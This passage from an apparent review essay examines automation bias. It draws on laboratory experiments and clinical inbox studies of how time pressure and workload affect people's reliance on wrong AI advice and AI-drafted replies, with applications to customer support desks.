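| Cost-benefit | More, if sending a draft is quicker than writing | Fewer corrections, except where mistakes are costly | More, mainly in routine cases |
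| Corner-cutting | More, if drafts are the quickest way to keep up | Fewer corrections, with little recovery afterwards | More, and still high after the rush |
| Ignoring the drafts | Less | Fewer drafts to edit | Fewer from drafts, but possibly more from hasty typing |

Editing is the least useful of these measures. Every theory is consistent with fewer edits, and a rise in the share of used drafts that agents send unedited could even be a good sign. If busy agents use only the drafts they can see at once are right, they will send a larger share of them unchanged and make fewer mistakes. How often agents use drafts is easy to count and better distinguishes the last theory from the others. Ni and colleagues' records of how many chats each Taobao agent had open make it possible to compare usage at different levels of concurrency.

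The only way to tell whether customers are worse off is to count errors in the replies they receive. The count has to include replies that agents wrote themselves. Otherwise, a support desk will seem to have improved if its agents abandon the drafts and type careless answers instead.

Even a rise in errors wouldn't prove that agents had checked less, because the drafts themselves may have been worse. Queues often grow because something has changed, such as a courier strike or a new returns policy, and the assistant is then most likely to draw on an outdated article. If the share of wrong drafts doubles from 5% to 10% and agents still catch 70% of them, the share of wrong replies that customers receive also doubles, from 1.5% to 3%.

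## Laboratory experiments on wrong advice, workload and time pressure

On a live support desk, it is hard to tell whether agents checked less or the drafts got worse. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters decide which advice is wrong and how long people have to respond. They can give the same bad advice to a relaxed group and a hurried group and count how many people in each follow it. The participants have been students, online volunteers, radiologists and pathologists rather than support agents, which matters more for some findings than for others.

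### Wrong advice with the right answer in view

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had the monitoring aid. Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no alert for six of these, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

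Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that came without an alert, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges could not.

The students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so excessive trust doesn't explain why they followed its mistakes. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up with 144 students, participants obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions on average, and working in pairs rather than alone made no difference.

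The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A drafting assistant could similarly raise the overall share of correct replies, so a support manager would have to examine the cases with wrong drafts to find the new mistakes.

Professionals also follow wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the category. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

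| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced group's accuracy was 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. Some of that gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, and because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

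Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study that did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The missed cancers are omission errors, like the missed gauges. An agent who doesn't notice that the kettle draft leaves out the 48-hour limit might likewise have remembered the limit when writing the reply from scratch.

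People may follow bad advice from a machine for much the same reasons that they follow it from a person. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the experimenters gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A new support agent can also copy a wrong answer from an experienced colleague, but the colleague doesn't draft a reply to every customer as the AI does.

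### Why people miss rare errors

In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and in the flight task the aid failed on 12% of events. Refund drafts at a well-run desk are probably wrong less often. Research on visual search suggests that agents are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

In a typical experiment on the low-prevalence effect, volunteers look for a target in cluttered images, such as a weapon in X-rays of luggage. They miss a much larger share of the targets when one image in a hundred contains a weapon than when half do. One reason is that they stop searching sooner, because stopping early has nearly always been right. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target. Some of the misses seem to be slips, in which people press the "nothing there" button out of habit and notice a moment too late. An agent who sends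 drafts with one click could easily make the same kind of slip.

People start to want stronger evidence when wrong drafts are rare because most of their suspicions turn out to be unfounded. Suppose an agent feels that something is off with 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones. If half of all drafts are wrong, the feeling is justified 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 89% of the time, and the agent will soon learn to act on it. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, the feeling is justified only 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099) = 7.5% of the time. An agent who opens the order record after every such feeling will then find nothing about twelve times out of thirteen, and might well stop looking, even though they are as good at sensing bad drafts as before.

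If the effect carries over from images to written replies, laboratory experiments will tend to underestimate the share of errors that agents miss. The experiments also contain a much higher share of errors than real work does. A desk where 1% of drafts are wrong and agents miss 80% of those errors sends customers fewer wrong replies than a desk where 10% are wrong and agents miss 20%.

### One task or several

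Every student in the flight experiment was busy with a joystick, so the results can't show how much of the trouble came from having several things to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this directly by having people monitor an automated system with and without other tasks. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. They became complacent when they had other tasks at the same time, which the researchers present as the first evidence of how complacency affects performance.

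This fits the attention theory's prediction that the number of chats an agent handles at once matters more than the length of the queue. Capping open chats might therefore improve checking more than hiring enough people to shorten the queue.

Research by Lyell, Coiera and colleagues, summarised in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), indicates that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. One possible reason is verification complexity, the work it takes to find out whether the automated output is right. A gauge takes only a glance to check, but a complicated check can overload someone who has nothing else to do, because checking uses some of the same limited mental capacity as the task itself. In medical work such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs, Lyell and Coiera's pooled results suggest that a faulty support system raises the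 likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

The two findings are consistent if extra tasks mostly affect errors that people could catch by paying attention. An agent handling one chat is likely to notice that a draft answers the wrong question, but may still miss a wrong refund rule because reading the chat closely won't reveal it. None of these experiments varied both the number of tasks and the difficulty of checking in a support setting, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, capping the number of open chats would do less to prevent errors like the wrong refund rule.

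### Adding a clock

Busy people also have less time for each decision. Three research teams have recently tested how time pressure affects the use of AI advice, each applying the pressure in a different way.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again, this time with predictions from a real AI system, which were very accurate on about half of the images and often far from correct on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for one kind of DNA test.

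In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024), online volunteers prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Each alien had its own symptoms and rules, which determined one best medicine, one acceptable but inferior medicine and several wrong ones. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Under time pressure, participants saw how much of their shift remained and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per patient. After 60 seconds, the timer turned red and kept running, but participants could still answer. This timer resembles a handling-time target more closely than the other two clocks do.

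Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. In the second of three studies, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had unlimited time.

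Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as if it were one's own. This was common in their first study, which had 359 participants and no time limit. Participants who could use ChatGPT consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

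Here is how the clocks affected reliance on poor advice:

| Experiment | Measure | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | Wrong or inferior recommendations accepted | 51% | 56% |
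| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Wrong or inferior recommendations accepted | 41% | 59% |
| Shaw and Nave, second study | Wrong answers followed after consulting the AI | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The rows don't agree, and some of them need explaining.

The pathologists changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one after wrong advice in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. The 560 include the many cases where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 27% two weeks later, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without advice.

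The second row measures how far the experts moved toward the AI's estimate. If an expert first said 20%, the AI said 40% and the expert settled on 30%, the expert moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a small but statistically significant change. So hurried pathologists relied a little more on the AI, but they gave up the same number of correct judgements as they did without the countdown.

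Swaroop and colleagues ran two experiments with the same puzzles and got different results, apparently because they assigned time pressure differently. In the first, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Acceptance of poor AI recommendations was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. But participants kept working quickly after a timed shift, so the untimed shifts that followed were also hurried. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for twenty minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. Among those who always saw the AI's recommendation first, acceptance of poor recommendations was 41% without timers and 59% with them, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

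The habit that spoiled the first experiment fits Oliva and Sterman's theory of corner-cutting, which predicts that people will keep working at a hurried pace after the rush that caused it has ended. In the experiment this happened within minutes, even though no manager had made the faster pace a target.

### Hurry makes people worse with or without advice

Customers care how often people follow bad advice, but also how wrong the reply is and whether a hurried agent would have done any better alone.

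In Shaw and Nave's second study, time pressure lowered accuracy with and without AI, but it did not increase the serious damage done by wrong advice. On a puzzle for which no AI was available, 46.9% of participants answered correctly without a time limit and 32.6% with one. Among people who used the AI at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where it was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1% under the time limit. They scored about 26 percentage points below the unaided baseline without the limit and about 20 points below with it.

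The AI's wrong answers in this experiment were also the ones people tend to think of on their own. Someone who reads that the ball costs ten cents and answers ten cents counts as following the AI, even if they would have given that answer anyway, which inflates the follow rate of around 75%. The drop in accuracy in the first study, from 45.8% to 31.5% with wrong advice, is a fairer measure. Shaw and Nave also scored late answers as incorrect, so part of the harm from the time limit comes from people who didn't answer in time, which is not how a support chat usually fails.

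Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment gives the best argument that relying more on AI under pressure can be sensible. Participants scored one point for choosing the best medicine and half a point for the inferior one. Hurrying lowered their average score from 0.66 to 0.51 without AI, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 when they saw the AI's recommendation from the start, even though hurried participants accepted many more poor recommendations. The AI alone would have scored 0.70, much better than a hurried person working alone. Copying it more often lowered the hurried participants' scores only slightly on average and saved a lot of time. They took 41 seconds per patient, compared with 76 for those without timers.

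At those average times, a participant treats about 16 aliens in twenty minutes without time pressure and 29 with it. With 40% of recommendations wrong or inferior, the unhurried participant accepts between two and three poor ones and the hurried participant about seven. The hurried participant also earns roughly 22 points, compared with 12 for the unhurried one. A support manager could correctly describe such a result as a great success or as a near-tripling of bad replies. Which matters more depends on how much harm the bad replies do, and half of the "poor" recommendations here were for medicines that worked.

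The evidence that time pressure made the consequences worse for the pathologists comes from the 38 cases in which they gave up a correct judgement. Their new estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without time pressure and 27.8 under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred but seemed to make it more severe. However, each average comes from just 19 cases, and the cases within each group vary by 17 to 21 points around it. A rough calculation that treats the cases as independent puts the standard error of the difference at about six points, so a gap of eight could easily arise by chance. Rosbach and colleagues present the difference only as a description. The increase in the weight given to advice is better supported, and it would make wrong advice pull people further from the truth, so the severity result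 is plausible but needs a larger experiment.

Across all 560 estimates, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts moved an estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. An assistant can therefore make answers more accurate on average and still cause more wrong decisions than it corrects. Refunds have similar thresholds, so a reply can be better written and more complete than the agent's own and still give the customer the wrong decision.

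### Why some clocks increase reliance

Older experiments also disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues in which people relied on it more when time was short, and work by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less.

When the time pressure occurs may explain part of the difference. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people made a decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. Shortening the time before the first decision did not consistently make them rely on the AI more, while shortening it after the recommendation usually made them rely on it less, presumably because they had already answered and needed time to reconsider. In a study by Rastogi and others, people saw the AI's prediction from the start while predicting students' performance,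 and those with more time moved further from it when it conflicted with their own knowledge.

In both cases, people short of time stay near whatever answer they already have. If the AI supplies the first answer, hurry favours the AI, and if they have already formed their own, hurry favours that. Swaroop and colleagues' main result fits, since reliance rose most clearly among people who saw the recommendation before they had worked anything out. (Making people answer first is one of the remedies that researchers have tried, and the increase was smaller in the group that had to do so.)

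Effort probably matters as well. Under time pressure, Shaw and Nave's participants had 30 seconds to open a chat, ask about the puzzle and read the reply. They used the AI on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without the time limit, and followed its correct answers 67.4% of the time, compared with 80.3%. If late answers were counted as not following the AI, time pressure could still have increased reliance among people who answered in time. But consulting the AI may also have been too slow to be a useful shortcut.

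Some drafting assistants automatically show a finished draft next to the customer's message, while others, such as Webex, require the agent to request one. Agents who see drafts automatically are like the volunteers who saw the recommendation first, so they should rely on drafts more during busy periods. Agents who have to request drafts might request fewer when hurried, but be less careful with the ones they get. No experiment has compared the two arrangements under time pressure, so these predictions rest on comparisons between studies that also differ in many other ways.

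In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, some participants saw the AI's recommendation first for a random selection of patients and had other arrangements for the rest. Without timers, they accepted more poor recommendations than participants who always saw the recommendation first. With timers, the difference disappeared, perhaps because reliance was already high. So a company that shows drafts only for certain questions can't assume that agents will be more critical of drafts because they see fewer of them.

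In the laboratory experiments, pressure sometimes increased reliance on bad advice. It clearly did so in one of the four comparisons of how often people followed such advice, and the pathologists gave the AI's estimates more weight under pressure. Pressure worsened results much more consistently, but largely because people performed worse in general, and good advice offset some of that decline. The claim that pressure makes each instance of following bad advice more damaging has the least support.

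### A waiting customer, a known product and months of practice

No real person was waiting for a reply in these experiments. The aliens in Swaroop and colleagues' task were imaginary, and a participant who treated one badly lost at most a chance at a $3 bonus for the best performance. A customer who keeps typing "hello?" may hurry an agent more than a timer does, because people dislike leaving someone unanswered. But the customer can also make the agent more careful, because a false promise will hurt someone the agent has just been talking to. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

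The time limits were also artificial. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, their first account of the pathology experiment, that real deadlines come from the volume of cases rather than a countdown on each one. A pathologist with forty slides to read can spend a minute on a difficult one and less time on the easy ones. A support agent can likewise spend longer on a refund and less time on a greeting. The ten-second and thirty-second limits ruled this out, so they may have produced more careless answers on hard cases than a long queue would.

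Support agents also know their product, whereas the volunteers had to learn each alien's rules from scratch. An agent who has handled returns for a year knows the usual policy and may spot a wrong deadline immediately. The expert studies suggest that this experience helps. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than the least experienced, and pathologists with longer experience tended to rely less on the AI. Product knowledge is less useful against errors about details of an individual customer's case, such as who sold the kettle.

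Practice with the assistant might have the opposite effect from experience with the product. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to make their supposed AI credible. An agent may see thousands of good drafts before a harmful one, and so has far more reason to stop checking. Practice could also teach agents which kinds of drafts fail, but only if they find out about the failures. The flight task took a little over an hour and the alien task about 40 minutes including the questionnaires, which is too short to show which effect is stronger.

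Still, participants in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment settled into habits quickly. Those who accepted the most poor recommendations in the first ten minutes tended to accept the most in the last ten, with or without timers. They were also quicker on average. Personality questionnaires predicted hardly any of this. If support agents differ in the same way, a desk-wide average could hide a few people who send most of the unchecked replies, and a busy period might affect those people much more or much less than their colleagues.

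The experiments also leave out the main attraction of a draft, which is that it saves the agent from writing the reply. A pathologist types two digits whether they accept the AI's 61% or enter 40% instead. An agent who rejects the kettle draft has to look up the right policy and write sixty words to an already annoyed customer. Accepting bad advice saved the pathologists almost no work, yet they gave it nearly as much weight as their own earlier judgement.

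## Clinicians answering patients from AI drafts: simulations and live inboxes

Unlike the pathologists, doctors and nurses who answer patients' messages can choose to start from an AI draft or a blank page. Nearly 90% of American health systems have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can write to their clinic. Epic, which makes medical records software, can show the clinician an AI draft next to the patient's message, with one button to use the draft and another to start blank. Clinicians who reject the draft have to write the reply themselves, and they have many to write. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, cite a 157% rise in portal messages during the pandemic and call these messages a leading factor in clinicians' burnout.

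In simulations, researchers can plant errors in the drafts and count how many remain in the replies. In live inboxes, the patients are real, but researchers mostly see only what clinicians do with the drafts. The results look contradictory because clinicians in simulations send most of what the AI wrote, errors included, while those in live inboxes ignore most of the drafts.

### Four faulty drafts

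Biro and colleagues published the most direct test in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians had to review each draft, edit it if necessary and "send" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

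- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent;
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis. On average, a physician missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one error.

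Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that monitored only unedited replies would have overlooked these edited replies.

The vaccination error resembles the outdated returns policy in the kettle store, because a physician has to know or look up the current rule to catch it. The blood clot and ketoacidosis errors are more worrying because the warning signs were in the patients' messages, so the physicians could have caught them without opening another screen. But they had to form their own view of what was wrong, and the draft already contained one. Biro and colleagues suggest that a plausible answer can stop people from considering other diagnoses.

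After the task, 90% of the 20 physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent a reply containing an error, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent one. Some may have meant that the drafts were safe if a physician reviewed them, but these errors had passed that review.

Every message came with a draft, so the experiment can't show how many physicians would have missed the blood clot when writing from scratch. Biro and colleagues list burnout and workload as possible causes, but they did not compare busy physicians with rested ones. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, which is probably a higher share than in most real inboxes. People searching X-ray images are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. If the same is true of physicians checking drafts, they could miss an even larger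 share of errors at work.

### When the draft supplies the judgement

An earlier simulation shows that an AI draft can change what a doctor advises even when the doctor edits the draft. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 100 questions from cancer patients, which an oncologist edited for realism. Six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered a set of questions as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered the replies acceptable to send.

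In 11 of 156 ratings, or about 7%, the doctors thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one rating they saw a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was. Because the doctors rated unedited drafts, the ratings don't show how much harm would have reached patients. The hospital group, Mass General Brigham, also reports that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing.

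The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians sorted the content into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. In these categories, the edited replies differed clearly from the doctors' own, but not measurably from the drafts. The drafts contained less than the doctors' own replies about what the patient or clinician should do next, and much more general education.

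The doctors also agreed with each other more when they used drafts. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.10 when writing alone and 0.52 with drafts. Chen and colleagues point out that doctors may have adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the model to phrase their own. In that case, if the model's assessment is wrong, several doctors will make the same mistake.

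### Advice that is "not completely wrong"

Neither simulation shows whether the doctors failed to read the drafts or read them and accepted them. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this from nine eye surgeons in India. They answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft directly, or telling the model what to change.

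When they could edit directly, the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts and sent the other 76% as they were. They spent an average of 27.9 seconds on each answer overall and 50.2 seconds on each one they edited, which implies about 21 seconds for each draft they left alone. The answers in this condition averaged 335 characters, roughly the length of the kettle draft, so an average reader would need about 15 seconds to read one. Most of the surgeons probably read most of the drafts, although they may have sent some after only a glance.

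In group discussions afterwards, the clinicians explained why they hadn't changed the drafts more. One draft told patients that they could wash their hair after one week. A surgeon who normally tells them to wait two weeks left it alone because it was "not completely wrong". The surgeon saw the conflict and followed the machine anyway, which in Skitka's terms is a commission error. A support agent who usually says refunds take ten days, to be safe, could likewise send a draft that promises one in five.

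Although the surgeons edited the drafts only lightly, other surgeons who didn't know how each answer had been produced rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. They rated answers written from scratch as harmful 14 times and directly edited drafts seven times. Answers written from scratch were often very short. One patient who asked about taking blood-pressure medicine on the day of surgery was told only to follow the doctor's instructions.

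The questions were general, though, and came without a patient's record, so any errors in the drafts would be about cataract surgery in general rather than conflicts with a particular patient's notes.

### How often clinicians use drafts in live inboxes

Clinicians working in a live inbox can ignore the draft, which most simulations don't allow. Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) covers nine clinics in Colorado. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analyses the activity logs of 75 staff in New York, and *Poetic or Prosaic?* covers 30 primary care physicians at another large health system. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*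 (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), the only one of these studies from outside the United States, covers 100 clinicians at a hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands.

| Study | Rate of use | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 20% | Replies for which a draft was available, averaged across clinicians |
| Mandal and colleagues | 19.4% | Cases in which a draft was shown |
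| English and colleagues | 12% | All drafts generated |
| *Poetic or Prosaic?* | 11% | Drafts shown to physicians |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 58% | Replies sent |

These rates mostly count clicks on the button that starts a reply from the draft, so they include drafts that the clinician then deleted. This explains much of Groningen's high figure. Of the replies that began with a draft, only 43% matched more than a tenth of it in their final text, by the researchers' main measure. That is about a quarter of all replies, which is much closer to the American rates. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because even the replies below the cut-off overlapped considerably with their drafts by a second measure.

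Rates of unedited sending are harder to find. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in live inboxes. In one of the seven, by Afshar and others, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts at first and 35.8% in a later period that also included nurses. They used only 2.6% with little or no editing. In a Colorado survey, five of 43 physicians and other senior clinicians agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, also reports low use in live inboxes and a nearly universal need for edits.

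Results differed widely between professions. At Stanford, clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts, while physicians and other senior clinicians in the same clinics used 15%. In Colorado, 11 of 12 nurses thought the tool helped them reply faster, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and other senior clinicians. English and colleagues suggest that physicians may get the more complex messages, which are harder for the model. One patient wrote about yellowish fluid running from a nostril, and the draft said that fluid might be leaking from around the brain. That might have suited a neurosurgery clinic, but the model had no information about which kind of clinic it was writing for.

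Clinicians in the live studies were also using old models, mostly versions of GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 on a five-point scale, while the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need less editing. Clinicians could therefore be using drafts much more often now, but the comparison did not take place in a live inbox.

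### Where the time goes

Clinicians would probably use more drafts if the drafts saved them a lot of time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest live test of whether they do. At the University of California San Diego, 52 volunteer physicians were randomly assigned to get drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and both groups were compared with 70 colleagues who had none. With drafts, physicians took 21.8% longer to start a reply after opening a message. The time they spent writing did not change significantly, and their replies became 17.9% longer.

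The increase in reading time is too small for the physicians to have read every draft in full before they started replying. They had previously read for a median of about 26 seconds, so a 21.8% increase is roughly six seconds. Two drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues print in full have 103 and 160 words, which would take an average reader 26 and 40 seconds. Some messages had no draft, and physicians could also read a draft after clicking to start from it, which counted as writing time. Still, they probably dismissed many drafts after a few words. By default, the software added a notice that the physician had reviewed and edited the message. Such a review has legal consequences in California, but the notice is not evidence that it happened, because the software added it automatically.

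In Groningen, physicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds to start the reply and 74 to write it, while those who began with a blank page took 34 and 88. Those who used the draft therefore spent 19 more seconds reading and 14 fewer writing. Total time per reply was about the same, at 153 and 157 seconds.

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians in New York took a median of 331 seconds to reply when they started from an AI draft and 355 seconds when they didn't. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for easier messages. The system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading the draft as well as the patient's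 message adds 135% to the reading time.

Clinicians can easily lose the small saving on a few replies by looking at drafts they don't use. Suppose that of 100 messages with drafts, 20 get a reply and four of those replies start from the draft. If each of the four saves 24 seconds, the clinicians save 96 seconds in total. They lose time overall if they spend more than one second on average glancing at each of the other 96 drafts.

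The Indian simulation helps explain why the live studies found so little time saved. Sharma and colleagues' surgeons took 52 seconds to write an answer and 50 to edit an AI draft, a difference that could be chance. Nearly all the time they saved came from drafts they left unedited. Dartmouth researchers suggest that editing can take physicians longer than writing. A clinician who checks and rewrites a draft therefore saves little time, if any, while one who sends it unchanged can save half a minute. If handling times fall sharply after drafts are introduced, a manager has reason to check how many of them people are changing.

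Drafts may still make the work easier. At Stanford, task load scores fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and exhaustion also declined, even though the clinicians spent no less time on replies. Editing may be less tiring than writing from scratch. But only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, the study had no comparison group, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may have improved the scores.

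### Why the simulations and the logs disagree

The two sets of results mostly measure different things. Biro and colleagues tested how often physicians miss an error in a draft they have to work from, while the live studies recorded how often clinicians choose to work from a draft. Clinicians could be good at rejecting poor drafts and still often miss errors in the ones they accept.

Chen and colleagues at Stanford, a different team from the one in Boston, found evidence that clinicians tend to reject drafts with more errors. They ran an automated error checker on the drafts for 1,570 live messages. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians had used and 0.69 in those they had discarded. The clinicians were especially good at avoiding drafts that left a question unanswered, addressed the patient by the wrong name or included another patient's data.

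Some clinical omissions, such as not telling a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used. Chen and colleagues had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws and miss subtler ones. But the evidence for this is thin. The checker found only 36 errors in the used drafts, and the increase of about one percentage point in missed escalations amounts to fewer than two errors. The checker could also make mistakes, and it assessed the drafts rather than the replies patients received.

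Even so, rejecting drafts can greatly reduce the number of wrong replies sent. If 150 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and clinicians must work from every draft, they send 100 wrong replies if they miss two thirds of the errors, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did. Clinicians might instead start from only 200 of the drafts, chosen well enough to cut the error rate from 15% to 6%, about the same reduction as at Stanford. Twelve of those drafts would be wrong, and if the clinicians again missed two thirds of the errors, they would send eight wrong replies. Far fewer errors would reach patients, even though the clinicians were no better at spotting them, because they would write most replies themselves.

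Low use of the drafts limits how many errors reach patients, but that protection would weaken if clinicians used more drafts because the drafts had improved. In the same example, clinicians who started from 800 drafts with a 6% error rate would send 32 wrong replies, four times as many as before.

Mistakes in the simulations also couldn't harm patients. Some physicians in Biro and colleagues' study may have been less careful because no child would die of ketoacidosis if they sent the wrong reply. At work, a clinician may also know the child and remember that they have diabetes. But people often take more care when they know researchers will examine their answers.

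The live records can't establish how many errors reach patients, because they show which button a clinician pressed, how long the reply took and how far the final text differs from the draft, but not whether the reply was right. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell for certain whether clinicians read the drafts they didn't use. Garcia and colleagues report no adverse safety signals, but their clinicians used only about 1,400 drafts during the five weeks. If one draft in a thousand had led to serious harm, it could easily have gone undetected.

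### What the inboxes reveal about busy periods

The main results from these inboxes compare professions, specialties and versions of the model's instructions, but not busy and quiet days. Researchers could use the time stamps in the logs to make that comparison, but for now there are only hints of how busy and quiet days differ.

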